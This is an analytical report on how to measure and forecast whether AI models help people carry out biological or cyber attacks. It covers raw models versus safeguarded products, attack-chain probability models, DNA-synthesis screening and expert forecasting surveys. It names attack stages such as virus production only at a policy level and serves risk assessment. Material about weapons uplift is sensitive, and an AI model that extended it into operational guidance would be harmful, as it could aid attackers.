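The argument for considering expert attackers is that they already have most of the necessary skills, so a small amount of help may remove their last obstacle. They can also ask better questions and recognise bad answers, which should let them benefit from a new model before novices do. Past attacks also support taking experts seriously. Aum Shinrikyo had members with graduate training in science, and US investigators concluded that a government biodefence scientist sent the anthrax letters of 2001.

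One formula covers both arguments. If *N* people want to carry out an attack, and AI raises each person's chance of success from p₀ to p₁, the expected number of additional successes is *N* × (p₁ − p₀). If 1,000 of these people are novices, and AI raises each novice's chance from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000, that adds 0.09 expected successes. If another five are experts, and AI raises each expert's chance from 2% to 4%, that adds 0.10.

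In this invented example the two groups add almost the same risk, but most criteria would resolve differently for them. "At least five times as likely to succeed" resolves Yes for the novices, whose chance rose tenfold, and No for the experts, whose chance doubled. "At least one percentage point more likely" resolves the other way for both groups.

It isn't clear that AI helps novices most. Novices gained more in RAND's cyber trial, but in OpenAI's 2024 trial the biologists with doctorates gained more than the students, and neither trial was large enough to be conclusive. Anthropic found that people with more chemical expertise benefited more from Mythos 5. Reviewers of the model's biological work said its protocols remained superficial until an expert refined them.

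The same pattern appears in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1. Experts considered the attack scenarios they had developed with the model largely feasible. When Anthropic asked some of its science fellows to do the same, their plans were only marginally feasible. The fellows said they had to rely on their own subject knowledge to get useful answers. The comparison is informal, because the experts rated their own scenarios and nobody worked without the model.

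Experts may also gain mainly in speed, which a count of completed tasks would not show. In the June exercise on crop disease, graders estimated that the teams' plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, averaging 72.5. Anthropic says the two-person teams finished in 16 hours. When Anthropic repeated the exercise in September, seven of nine participants told it that the task would have been impossible without the model. These are impressions rather than measurements, but saving weeks could matter a great deal to a team that can already do the work.

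By mid-2026, no public laboratory trial was known to have tested whether AI helps experts. The newer evidence from experts in Anthropic's September assessment again came from plans and ratings, and no such trial seems to have appeared since. This is probably the most important gap in the evidence, because laboratory results for novices are a poor guide to how much AI helps people who already have the manual skills.

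Experts are hard to compare with each other, since a recent graduate and a professor with 20 years' experience may both qualify. One solution is for each expert to do two different but equally hard tasks, one with AI and one without. Half the experts would use AI first. Suppose completion times vary between experts with a standard deviation of 10 days, while the difference between each expert's two times has a standard deviation of only 6 days. To have a 90% chance of detecting a three-day reduction, a trial with separate groups would need about 470 experts, while one that compared each expert with themselves would need about 45.

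Experts are the better choice for early warning, because a model will probably help them before it can guide a novice through a whole sequence of attack steps. A question about how many people AI could turn into capable attackers is better tested with novices. Trained biologists who are new to weapons work fall between these groups, and a question about them would also cover the gap in the companies' thresholds.

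### The raw model and the product

A raw model is one tested without the product's refusals, filters and access limits. Its results show what people could get from the model if someone stole it, if its developer released it openly or if its safeguards failed. Results for the product show what most people can get today.

The right version of the model to test depends partly on the attacker. A novice working alone will normally use whatever is on sale or free to download, but a government may have other options. Anthropic thought a highly sophisticated state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of getting access to Mythos 5's biological capabilities without safeguards, for example by stealing the model. It did not believe such states were making this a priority.

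A trial that gives novices a frontier model without safeguards therefore tests a combination that is uncommon today. It can still be useful as a warning, since novices would have that combination if an equally capable model became freely available. But it shouldn't settle what novices can do with current products. Similarly, a trial that gives experts a heavily filtered product is weak evidence of what a state could do after stealing the model.

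### One set of weights under two names

The word "model" can be confusing. For example, Anthropic says Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.1 have identical weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model responds. They differ in their safeguards and in who can use them. Anthropic used a third version, which it calls "helpful-only", for much of its weapons-related testing.

| Version | Safeguards | Who can use it |
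|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only | None by design, but it occasionally refused or did worse than it could | Anthropic and its testers |
| Mythos 5.1 | Looser limits in biology and cybersecurity | Vetted people and organisations |
| Fable 5.1 | Additional filters in both fields | The general public |

Anthropic reports a score of 58% on the VCT for Mythos 5.1. Suppose the invented Question A, which asks for a score from "a model that the public can use", had required 57% rather than 90%. A resolver who defines a model by its weights would say Yes, because the public can use those weights through Fable 5.1. One who defines it as a product would say the score belongs to a version the public can't use directly. Even that is somewhat debatable, since any business with Claude's Enterprise plan can use a security product that runs on Mythos 5.1.

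In its September system card, Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as having "more permissive safeguards" in one place and "no safeguards" in another. It also says that it ran all the evaluations in the section on catastrophic risks on the final version, but later says that several scores came from an earlier helpful-only version. A question about "the unsafeguarded model" could therefore refer to either Mythos 5.1 or the helpful-only version. Anthropic expected the helpful-only and final models from June to be about equally capable, but did not compare them directly.

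The product can be even harder to define, because another model may answer some of the questions. When a filter on the June product, Fable 5, detects a restricted topic, Anthropic's apps pass the request to the company's latest Opus model, then Opus 4.8. Developers who connect to Fable 5 directly get a refusal instead, unless they have set up a fallback.

Anthropic reported VCT scores of 56% for Mythos 5 and 47% for Opus 4.8. If the pass mark were 50%, Fable 5 would fail in the app once filters sent more than two-thirds of the questions to Opus 4.8. Without that fallback, it would fail once filters blocked more than about 11% of them. Both figures assume that the filters catch easy and hard questions equally often, and that Fable 5 would otherwise match Mythos 5's 56%. The same weights could therefore pass in the app and fail on the same day through a direct connection without the fallback.

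### What 89.6% does and doesn't measure

The choice between the raw model and the product would hardly matter if safeguards did little to slow people down. Zhang and colleagues seem to support this view, writing in their summary that 89.6% of participants with AI "reported little difficulty" obtaining information relevant to dangerous uses of biology, despite safeguards.

The detailed results are weaker than that sentence suggests. Zhang and colleagues used language models to classify what participants wrote, mostly in free text, and 89.6% of participants gave no indication of difficulty overcoming safeguards. Some of them may have met a refusal and not mentioned it, and others may never have triggered one. The same classification found AI refusals in 22.1% of the results for people working without AI, which suggests that the classification was unreliable.

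It is also unclear what the percentage counts. The study had 57 participants, but the percentages that Zhang and colleagues give for the AI condition can't all come from a group of 57 or fewer. They all fit a total of 77, with 69 showing no difficulty. The unit may be one person's work on one set of tasks, in which case some people are counted more than once.

The figure is still evidence that products from mid-2025 let many novices work on sensitive biology questions. It doesn't show that those people could have got help with an entire attack, or measure any one company's safeguards, because participants had access to models from several companies. Safeguards got in the way more in RAND's cyber trial, where half of the people with AI had requests refused. Neither study tested the additional filters Anthropic introduced with Fable 5, so neither should settle a question about 2026 products.

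### How far open-weight models lag

An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run. Its developer can't withdraw it or control how people change it, so the distinction between the raw model and the product largely disappears. The Frontier Model Forum says concerns about AI agents in biology may be greater for these models, because users could alter them in ways that defeat their safeguards.

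At a given level of capability, the distinction lasts for as long as open-weight models lag behind the best closed models. Peter Haigh forecasts that open-weight models will match Astra in cyber during 2027, roughly 4 to 15 months after Astra's release. This is one official's view, and the lag in biology could be different.

Measured lags also depend on the test. GLM-5.2 was further behind on AISI's full cyber attack than on AISI's narrow challenges. In biology, Llama 4 Maverick scored within a point of OpenAI's o1 on WMDP about four months after o1's release. But WMDP was already saturated, so a harder test might have shown a much longer lag. A question about when open-weight models "catch up" should specify a task that still separates the best models.

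A result for a raw closed model is therefore also a rough forecast of what the public will be able to use later. If such a model gives novices real help in a laboratory in early 2027, and the lag is 4 to 15 months, people could download a similar model between mid-2027 and mid-2028. The closed model's safeguards would only delay wider access unless developers also stopped releasing open-weight models at that level.

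### Wording that fixes both choices

The question below is about a novice who uses a public product:

> *Invented question F.* In the first randomized laboratory trial that meets the conditions below and appears after 1 January 2027, will the share of people who complete every task be at least five percentage points higher with AI than without it? Participants have an undergraduate degree in science or engineering, no more than two weeks of laboratory experience and at least 20 hours' practice with AI. They work alone, and each group has at least 400 people. The AI group uses one named product that the public can buy or download on the first day of the trial, with its normal refusals and filters in place. If the product passes a request to another model, the other model's answer counts. The other group has the internet with AI tools blocked. Everyone has eight weeks to complete the same series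 of harmless tasks, which independent experts chose before the trial because they require the skills for making a known pathogen. If nobody publishes such a trial by 31 December 2029, the resolver annuls the question.

A question about a state that had stolen the model would need different conditions for both:

> Participants work in teams of three. Each team includes a virologist with a doctorate and at least five years of laboratory experience, but nobody who has worked on weapons. The AI group uses a version of the model from which the developer has removed refusals and filters. The developer publishes the version's name and how often it still refused.

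The second version would also need a smaller minimum number of participants, because nobody is likely to recruit 400 teams of virologists. It would probably have to compare each team's results with and without the model, and measure the time saved as well as the share of tasks completed. Answering one question would not answer the other, because a Yes to the first would show that a product on sale gave novices practical help, while a Yes to the second would show how much a capable team could gain if the developer's security failed.

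## Models that multiply the steps of an attack

A Yes to Question F would cover only part of an attack, because the trial supplies the laboratory and materials and stops once the harmless product has been made. To estimate the chance of a whole attack, analysts usually model it as an attack chain, a sequence of steps that must all succeed, and multiply the probabilities of the steps.

### The chain formula

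If S₁ stands for success at the first step, S₂ for success at the second and so on, the probability that an attack with *n* steps succeeds is:

P(attack) = P(S₁) × P(S₂ | S₁) × P(S₃ | S₁, S₂) × … × P(Sₙ | S₁, …, Sₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given that", so the third factor is the chance of passing step three among people who have passed steps one and two. The formula is always true in this form, but many models simplify it by assuming that the steps are independent, meaning that passing one step doesn't change the chance of passing the next.

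Suppose an attack has seven independent steps and an attacker has a 50% chance at each:

| What AI changes | Chance that the whole chain succeeds | Compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.8% | 1 |
| One step rises to 90% | 1.4% | 1.8 times |
| All seven steps rise to 60% | 2.8% | 3.6 times |
| All seven steps rise to 90% | 48% | 61 times |

A small gain at every step raises the chance of a successful attack more than a large gain at one step. This limits what can be inferred from a knowledge proxy that covers only one step, such as troubleshooting. Even if AI made success at that step certain, the chance of a successful attack would only double, to 1.6%. Inferring a large increase in risk from a troubleshooting test therefore means assuming either that the AI also helps with the other steps or that troubleshooting was by far the hardest one. If the chance of success at troubleshooting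 had been 5% rather than 50%, raising it to 90% would make the attack 18 times as likely to succeed.

### Many weak attackers or a few strong ones

In *Who Should We Fear More*, Sandberg and Nelson (2020) modeled an attack as a chain of steps to ask whether many attackers with limited resources or a few powerful ones pose the greater biological risk. In their model, an attacker's chance of passing each step rises with the attacker's power along an S-shaped curve. Power is distributed among attackers according to a power law, so weak attackers are very common and strong ones very rare.

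According to *Who Should We Fear More*, if an event occurred, a strong attacker would probably be responsible, even though weak attackers are far more numerous. But weak attackers quickly overtake strong ones as the number of steps falls. Suppose 10,000 weak attackers each have a 10% chance of passing each step, 10 strong attackers each have an 80% chance, and everyone tries once. With seven steps, the expected number of successes is 0.001 for the weak group and 2.1 for the strong group. With four steps the figures are 1 and 4.1, and with three they are 10 and 5.1. Montague (2023) summarises the paper as arguing that weak attackers, as a class, represent most of the danger, but in the model that is true only for attacks with few steps.

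Removing a step can therefore matter more than making it easier. Experts may remain the main threat if a model coaches novices through all seven steps, but novices could become the main threat if a service does four of the steps for them. When the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one limits attackers most, so help with the easy steps changes little.

### From benchmark scores to estimates of damage

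Newer models add a link between AI test scores and the chance of passing each step. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a report led by the research organisation SaferAI, modelled nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. In simplified form, each model multiplies four factors:

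expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

The chance of success is itself broken into steps, taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue that sorts intruders' actions into 14 tactics. Murray and colleagues kept a tactic only if failing at it would clearly ruin the attack. They first used past incidents and expert review to estimate every factor, assuming AI gave attackers no real help. They then asked how each factor would change if attackers had an AI that could solve benchmark tasks of a given difficulty. The tasks came from Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges, and BountyBench, which uses 40 real software weaknesses from programmes that pay people to report them.

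Nine cybersecurity experts made these estimates for one of the nine risk models, in two rounds with a discussion in between. Language models simulating experts generated the estimates for the other eight. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), describes the general approach.

In seven of the nine models, the AI systems of the time raised the estimated damage, and an AI that could reliably solve every benchmark task raised it much further. Neither weak nor strong attackers consistently benefited more from AI. All four factors contributed to the increase, so criteria that count only successful attempts would miss part of it. If AI raised each factor by 20%, the expected damage would roughly double, but a trial would show only that people were 20% more likely to succeed.

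Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers, which seems right. The link between a benchmark score and an attacker's success is based on expert judgment and has not been measured. The experts disagreed far more about the number of attackers and attempts than about probabilities, and their disagreement about uplift grew as the tasks became harder. Neither benchmark covers deceiving people, so the estimates for phishing are based on an AI's skill at hacking software. The models also assume that attackers can use all of the AI's capabilities, so the estimates apply to a raw AI model rather than a product.

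Multiplication makes such uncertainty worse. Suppose an attack has seven steps with the same chance of success, and an analyst knows only that this chance is between 40% and 60%. The estimated chance that the whole attack succeeds can then be anywhere from 0.16% to 2.8%.

GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses a six-parameter model that divides bioterrorism into stages. Its estimates draw on past cases, comparisons with other fields, interviews and a survey of forecasters, so they also depend heavily on judgement.

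### Checking independence against a real trial

Active Site's laboratory trial is a rare check on these models because it reported success rates for each task and for the full core sequence of cell culture, cloning and virus production. If success on each task were independent, multiplying the three rates would give roughly the share of people who completed all three.

| Calculation | With AI | Internet only |
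|---|---|---|
| Cell culture × cloning × virus production | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| Cloning × virus production | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Share who actually completed all three | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Multiplying all three rates predicts that one or two people in each group would finish and that AI would raise completion by about 60%. But four people finished with AI and five without it.

Part of the error comes from counting cell culture twice, because only people who had succeeded at it could attempt virus production. Leaving cell culture out of the multiplication makes the estimates more accurate, but they are still too low.

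The rest comes from differences between participants. In the internet group, 14 of 76 people succeeded at cloning, including five of the nine who produced the virus. If the two tasks were unrelated, an overlap that large would occur less than 1% of the time. In the AI group, four people succeeded at both tasks when chance alone would give about two, which is weak evidence of a link. Skill, persistence and attendance affect every task, and anyone who dropped out early failed most or all of them. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports that statistical models predicted results better when they included a term for each person's skill.

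Multiplying average pass rates can greatly underestimate how many people complete every step when skill varies between them. Suppose 10 of 100 novices are talented and pass each of three tasks 80% of the time, while the other 90 pass each task 10% of the time. The average pass rate is 17% per task, which gives 0.5% for all three tasks when multiplied. But about five people will finish, nearly all of them talented, so the true rate is about 5%, ten times the estimate. Sandberg and Nelson's model avoids some of this error because an attacker's power affects the chance of success at every step.

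The formula is exact when it uses the right conditional probabilities. In the internet group, 55.3% succeeded at cell culture, 21.4% of those people produced the virus, and 55.6% of those who produced it also completed cloning. The product is 6.6%, the same as the observed share who completed all three. But nobody could have known the last two figures without running the trial.

A forecast that allows for dependence between tasks can still be far off if its success rates for the individual tasks are wrong. When Active Site planned the trial, it assumed a moderate correlation between cell culture and virus production, which raised the expected completion rate for the internet group from about 13% to 18.8%. It also expected 58.5% of that group and 85.5% of the AI group to succeed at cloning, but only 18.4% and 15.6% did. For virus production, it expected 42% and 63%, and the actual rates were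 11.8% and 18.2%. The planners were much closer on cell culture, but their overestimates for the other two tasks made the forecast for the whole sequence far too high.

### Retries and alternative routes

A model that allows only one attempt at each step can underestimate an attacker's chance of success by orders of magnitude. If the chance of passing a step on one attempt is *p*, the chance of passing it at least once in *k* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. With a 20% chance per attempt and one attempt per step, a seven-step attack succeeds about once in 78,000 tries. If the attacker gets five attempts at each step, the chance of passing each step rises to 67% and the chance of completing the attack rises to 6%.

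In Active Site's trial, the median number of attempts needed to succeed at cell culture was four in the internet group and three in the AI group. A real attacker uses up time and materials on each attempt. Attempts are rarely independent, since someone who misunderstands a procedure may repeat the same mistake.

Attackers may also have more than one way past a step. Murray and colleagues distinguish three cases. With two independent techniques that each work 50% of the time, the chance of getting past the step is 25% if the attacker needs both to work, 75% if the attacker can try both and needs only one to work, and 50% if the attacker has time to try only one.

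When a novice has time to try only one of two techniques, AI can help by identifying the better one, even if it doesn't improve the novice's skill at either. Suppose one technique works 20% of the time and the other 60%. A novice who picks at random succeeds 40% of the time, while one who knows which to choose succeeds 60%. A test of how well people carry out each technique would not measure this gain.

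### Long lists of steps

Anyone can make an attack look almost impossible by dividing it into enough steps and giving each a modest probability. Critics sometimes call this the multiple-stage fallacy. The three core tasks in Active Site's trial contain 17 recorded steps. A forecaster would probably have considered a 70% chance per step generous for novices, but multiplying those chances gives 0.2%, about one twenty-eighth of the internet group's 6.6% rate. Matching that rate would require an 85% chance per step.

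People give such low numbers mainly because they picture a typical novice at every step. By step 15 the typical novice has dropped out, and those who remain are unusually able or persistent. Long lists also tend to include steps that an attacker could skip and to omit alternative routes. Murray and colleagues' rule about which tactics to keep helps exclude unnecessary steps. Another useful check is to estimate the probability of the whole attack directly and compare it with the product of the steps. If the direct estimate is 5% and multiplying the steps gives 0.05%, at least one of the two estimates needs revising.

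Leaving out a step has the opposite effect and makes an attack look too easy. Laboratory trials do this with acquisition.

### Getting the materials

Companies make DNA to order, and many of them screen orders for sequences linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins, which lowers the chance of success at one step in the chain. Suppose AI has raised all seven steps to 90%, so that 48% of attacks would succeed. If screening cuts the chance of getting the DNA to 10%, only 5% would. An attack needs every step to succeed, so a defence at one step can be very effective, just as a proxy that measures one step is weak evidence of danger. But if the attacker can also try a different source, with a 40% chance of success, the overall success rate rises to 24%.

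The published evidence on how well screening works is mixed. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* describes a study, published in *Science* in October 2025, in which screening software missed some protein sequences that AI had redesigned. The tests took place entirely on computers and did not show that the redesigned proteins would be dangerous. Screening companies had released fixes before the paper appeared. The study shows that screening software can fall behind AI and needs regular testing, but not how often an attacker would get a dangerous order through. It tested a defence and did not measure uplift, since it didn't compare people with and without AI.

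On 5 November 2026, the White House issued a policy on buying synthetic DNA, which takes full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who receives US federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers, screen orders with approved software and report the orders it flags. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will set the standards and test both the software and the suppliers. Researchers and institutions that violate the policy can lose their federal funding for up to five years.

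The main gap is that privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals don't have to comply. NTI points out that suppliers with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening, and wants Congress to extend the requirement to every supplier. NIST's work also depends on funding that it may not get. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of *Science*'s report, includes reactions from Drew Endy of Stanford, who calls the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress, and Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins, who warns that the policy leaves open other routes to a dangerous pathogen.

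The policy applies only in the United States, but foreign suppliers might adopt American requirements to keep their access to the US market. Hopkins (2026) made this argument in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, before the policy appeared.

Under the policy, the chance of acquiring DNA may be lower in 2028 than in 2026, even if AI improves every other step. Every factor in the chain should refer to the same date, because a 2025 laboratory result, a 2028 AI model and today's screening will never occur together.

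It is also unclear how much AI would help with acquisition. GovAI treats help with planning and carrying out the whole operation, including getting past defences, as something future systems might provide. None of the laboratory trials so far has tested such help.

### From a chain to a tree of questions

A chain gives one probability, which nobody can check until an attack happens or fails to happen. The Forecasting Research Institute's conditional-tree method adds questions that resolve earlier. Forecasters choose events that would change their forecast of the outcome. They then estimate how likely each event is, and how likely the outcome is if the event happens and if it doesn't. Each branch can divide again. Unlike a chain, a tree continues when an event doesn't happen, so it can include retries and alternative routes.

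For example, suppose the outcome is that, by the end of 2030, novices with AI complete a harmless equivalent of a whole attack in a published exercise, starting with the purchase of materials. A forecaster might consider two earlier questions, with these invented numbers:

| Earlier question | Chance of Yes | Outcome if Yes | Outcome if No | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a large laboratory trial find uplift? | 30% | 20% | 4% | 8.8% |
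| Does a model score 70% on the VCT? | 60% | 10% | 7% | 8.8% |

Both rows must give the same overall forecast, so comparing them is a consistency check. The trial is much more informative, because its result would move the forecast by 6.7 percentage points on average, compared with 1.4 for the test score. But the trial may never be run, and if the chance of a published trial is below about one in five, the test score is the better question, despite its weaker link to the outcome.

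A tree with three yes-or-no questions in a row has eight possible endings, and only one can happen. The conditional forecasts for the other seven are never scored, so forecasters have less reason to think hard about them.

The parts of an attack also differ in whether anyone will publish an answer:

| Part of the attack | Possible question | Prospect of a public answer |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Will a model score 70% on the VCT by the end of 2027? | Very good, from SecureBio's dashboard |
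| Laboratory work | Invented Question F | Depends on whether someone pays for the trial |
| Network intrusion | Will an AI agent take over a cyber range with active defenders? | Good, if AISI builds one and publishes the result |
| Acquisition | Will the US policy be in full force by the end of October 2027? | Very good, from the government |
| Acquisition | Will 90% of DNA suppliers catch dangerous orders in realistic tests by 2030? | Perhaps as a single total |
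| Intent | How many people will try? | Poor, because most of the evidence is secret |

The 90% figure is the funder Sentinel Bio's target for 2030. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, also want more than 80% of companies that provide synthetic DNA or benchtop machines to screen both orders and customers. But they want disclosures to leave enough uncertainty that a bad actor can't easily tell which suppliers might let an order through. That is a good reason to withhold individual suppliers' results, but a resolver would then have to accept a total without seeing the data behind it. The question should therefore name the body whose total will be used and state how many suppliers that body must test.

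The number of people who try is the hardest factor to check, although it multiplies all the others. A tree can't determine this number, but it can keep it separate from the other factors. Two forecasters who give very different chances of an attack can then find out whether they disagree about what AI can do or about how many people want to use it for harm. Murray and colleagues give a similar reason for publishing numbers they don't want anyone to rely on.

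## What forecasters infer from each kind of result

The Forecasting Research Institute has asked two panels questions much like those in the tree. Each panel estimated the risk of a deadly human-caused epidemic and then gave conditional forecasts, which are probabilities that assume some other event has happened. The first panel's forecasts assumed that AI had reached certain capabilities, including a high score on the VCT. The second panel predicted the outcome of Active Site's laboratory trial, and most of its members answered the risk questions again after learning the result.

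### A fivefold increase from a test score

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes the first survey as the largest study so far of expert views on how AI might enable the use of biological weapons. It covered 46 experts and 22 superforecasters, who had done well in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. Of the experts, 27 reported expertise in both biosecurity and wet-lab biology, and the rest had expertise in one.

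Participants estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then repeated the estimate for thirteen scenarios, each assuming that AI had reached a particular capability in the first quarter of 2026. *AI and biological risk*, an online post that forecasts when AI will cross dangerous thresholds, gives the superforecasters' medians and the results for a combined scenario:

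| Assumed result | Who answered | Yearly risk without the assumption | With it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI matches a top team of virologists on the VCT | Experts | 0.3% | 1.5% | 5 |
| The same | Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.7% | 1.8 |
| AI enables 50% of non-experts to synthesise influenza | Experts | 0.3% | 1.25% | 4.2 |
| Combined scenario | Experts | 0.3% | 2.3% | 7.7 |
| Combined scenario | Superforecasters | 0.38% | 3% | 7.9 |

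In the combined scenario, AI enables 10% of non-experts to synthesise influenza, produces plausible attack plans and helps non-experts acquire the relevant DNA 90% of the time. Experts rated this as more dangerous than a scenario in which 50% of non-experts could synthesise influenza, presumably because AI helps with more steps of the attack.

The institute's statement that the two groups gave similar results is true of the combined scenario but not of the VCT, which raised the experts' estimate fivefold but less than doubled the superforecasters'. GovAI's bioterrorism model is also closer to the combined scenario. It estimates that the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise 6.7-fold, from 0.15% to 1.0%, if AI helped another 10% of science graduates to synthesise such a pathogen and plan an attack. Forecasters therefore seem to agree more about what practical help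 at several steps would mean than about what a test score would.

A fivefold increase in a forecaster's risk estimate makes sense only if the forecaster considers the result unlikely. The 0.3% is an average over futures in which AI matches the team in early 2026 and futures in which it doesn't. If the risk is 1.5% in the first kind, the probability of that kind can be at most one in five, because a fifth of 1.5% is already 0.3%. Group medians don't have to obey this limit, but the experts did consider the result unlikely by early 2026. The median respondent in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* expected it after 2030.

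The survey ran from December 2024 to February 2025, according to a TIME article reposted by WISH Pittsburgh. By April, OpenAI's o3 could match a group of top-performing virologists, which was one of the survey's thirteen conditions. The institute and SecureBio had to run a separate comparison to establish this, because SecureBio's published expert scores came from people who worked alone. The institute thinks AI had probably also met another condition, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

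Even here the wording could have mattered, because a tie would count as matching the top team but not as outperforming it. The institute's summary refers to AI "matching" the top team, but its chart shows forecasts of when AI will "outperform" the best of five teams.

### Why a test counted for as much as laboratory work

The experts gave at least as much weight to a high score on a written test as to AI enabling half of non-experts to synthesise influenza. This is odd because an AI that could help non-experts this much would have to solve the same sort of problems for them, so it would almost certainly do well on the test.

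If laboratory success occurs in a third of the high-score futures and the risk in that third is 1.25%, the risk in the other two-thirds would have to be about 1.6% for the average to be 1.5%. An epidemic would then have to be more likely if novices could not make the virus than if they could.

Chance could explain why the estimate for the test was slightly higher. With 46 experts, the median is the midpoint between the 23rd and 24th lowest answers, so it would be 1.25% if one of those experts said 1% and the other 1.5%. A few different answers could have reversed the order. But chance is a less satisfying explanation for why the two estimates were so close.

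The experts may have treated the score as a sign of how fast AI was improving. If they expected a pass in the 2030s, one in early 2026 would mean that progress was years ahead of their expectations and that the models of 2028 would be much more dangerous. This inference is reasonable, but they would have been even more surprised if half of non-experts could synthesise influenza in early 2026, so that scenario should have raised the estimate more.

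The experts may also have been thinking about different attackers in the two cases. The influenza scenario is about non-experts, while troubleshooting advice could also help trained biologists. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post about Active Site's trial, argues that uplift for experts matters more and comes first. But an AI that could guide half of non-experts through the work would presumably help experts too.

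People also find it hard to distinguish between small probabilities. Someone given thirteen worrying scenarios may decide that each is "several times worse than today" and give similar answers to all of them. The institute reports that some other capabilities raised the estimate by about as much as the VCT did. The difficulty of distinguishing small probabilities is probably the best explanation, because it accounts for both the similar numbers and their illogical order.

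Participants' written reasons would help settle the matter, but collecting them is risky in this field. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* describes an earlier tournament with 169 participants. The organisers asked for forecasts of catastrophic risk from pathogens but not for written reasons, which might have contained dangerous information.

### How much safeguards would remove

The same experts thought most of the added risk was preventable. For the scenario in which AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza, strong safeguards lowered their median estimate from 1.25% to 0.4%, removing about nine-tenths of the increase over the baseline. Their estimates were also close to the baseline for the milder scenario, in which AI enabled 10% of non-experts to do so.

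The safeguards specified in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* go well beyond current policy. Frontier models would have to be proprietary and protected against jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's refusals. Major economies would also have to make DNA suppliers screen both customers and orders. The American policy of November 2026 does not meet the screening condition because it leaves out privately funded buyers.

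The scenario is also hard to interpret, because it assumes AI help that working safeguards would remove for most non-experts. Part of the drop to 0.4% may therefore come from forecasters no longer making that assumption, and none of it is evidence that real safeguards are effective.

### What 77 people expected from the laboratory

The second survey had the advantage of a real result to compare with. Active Site contacted the Forecasting Research Institute in August 2025, while its trial was under way, and the institute surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. They predicted what share of novices would complete all three core tasks:

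| Group | Median forecast, internet only | Median forecast, with AI | Ratio of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The biosecurity experts' medians were between those of the other two groups. Every group overestimated the novices, and the virologists overestimated them the most. The virologists may have forgotten how long they took to learn the work, though you might expect them to stress how hard it is.

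The institute concludes that the superforecasters were the most accurate, which is true of their forecasts of the completion rates. But the virologists came closest on how much AI would multiply a novice's chances, because they expected the smallest proportional gain. The superforecasters were slightly closer on the gain in percentage points, expecting 8 points while the virologists expected 10. None of the differences between groups that the institute tested was statistically significant, so the survey is weak evidence that forecasting skill matters more than laboratory experience.

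Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again after learning the result. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Their estimates of whether novices could complete a full procedure for producing a virus fell much further. That difference is reasonable, because a major outbreak could also start with an expert, a government or a laboratory accident.

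It isn't clear how much of the revision was due to the trial. The 15 people who had predicted its results best, ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts, had the least reason to be surprised. Their median still fell from 0.18% to 0.10%, though more than half of them didn't lower their estimates. Respondents had also seen each other's forecasts by then, which may have pulled some estimates down. The institute says the panel's estimates moved closer together, but that could have happened because people learned something or copied each other.

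The institute also asked the panel what a repeat of the trial in 2026 would imply. The median risk estimate was 0.7% if 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, 1.3% if half succeeded with AI, and 0.3% if only 5% did. An overall estimate should be an average of the estimates for each possible outcome, but the panel's median after learning the actual result was 0.2%, lower than all three. Medians can break this rule even when every forecaster is consistent. Still, the gap is as large as the panel's revision from 0.3% to 0.2%, which is a reason not to read much into that revision.

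In the 25% scenario, AI makes novices five times as likely to succeed, but the panel's forecast of total risk only roughly doubles, from 0.3% to 0.7%. This may be because the definition of a human-caused outbreak includes accidents. Suppose that accidents account for 0.2 percentage points of the 0.3% and attacks for 0.1. If AI made attacks five times as likely and had no effect on accidents, the total would be 0.7%, matching the panel's forecast. This split is hypothetical, but it shows that the risk of attack can rise by a much larger factor than the total risk.

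The panel didn't expect anything close to fivefold uplift soon. Its median forecast was that 7% of novices with AI would finish in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 repeat. In a group of 77, that is about five and eight finishers, well below the 13 needed for a significant result in the original trial. If these forecasts are right, a repeat of the same size would probably find no significant uplift even in 2030. The institute is more cautious and points out that AI has improved faster on written tests than most forecasters expected.

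### Two panels that both started at 0.3%

Before the trial's results came out, the second panel's median risk estimate was 0.3%, the same as the first panel's. By then o3 had met the VCT condition that was supposed to raise the risk to 1.5%. But the two surveys differ in several ways:

| | First survey | Second survey |
|---|---|---|
| Whose median was 0.3% | 46 experts | 77 people, of whom 30 were superforecasters |
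| When they answered | December 2024 to February 2025 | After Active Site's approach in August 2025 |
| The event in 2028 | More than 100,000 deaths | At least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage |
| Accidents | Described only as "human-caused" | Explicitly included |

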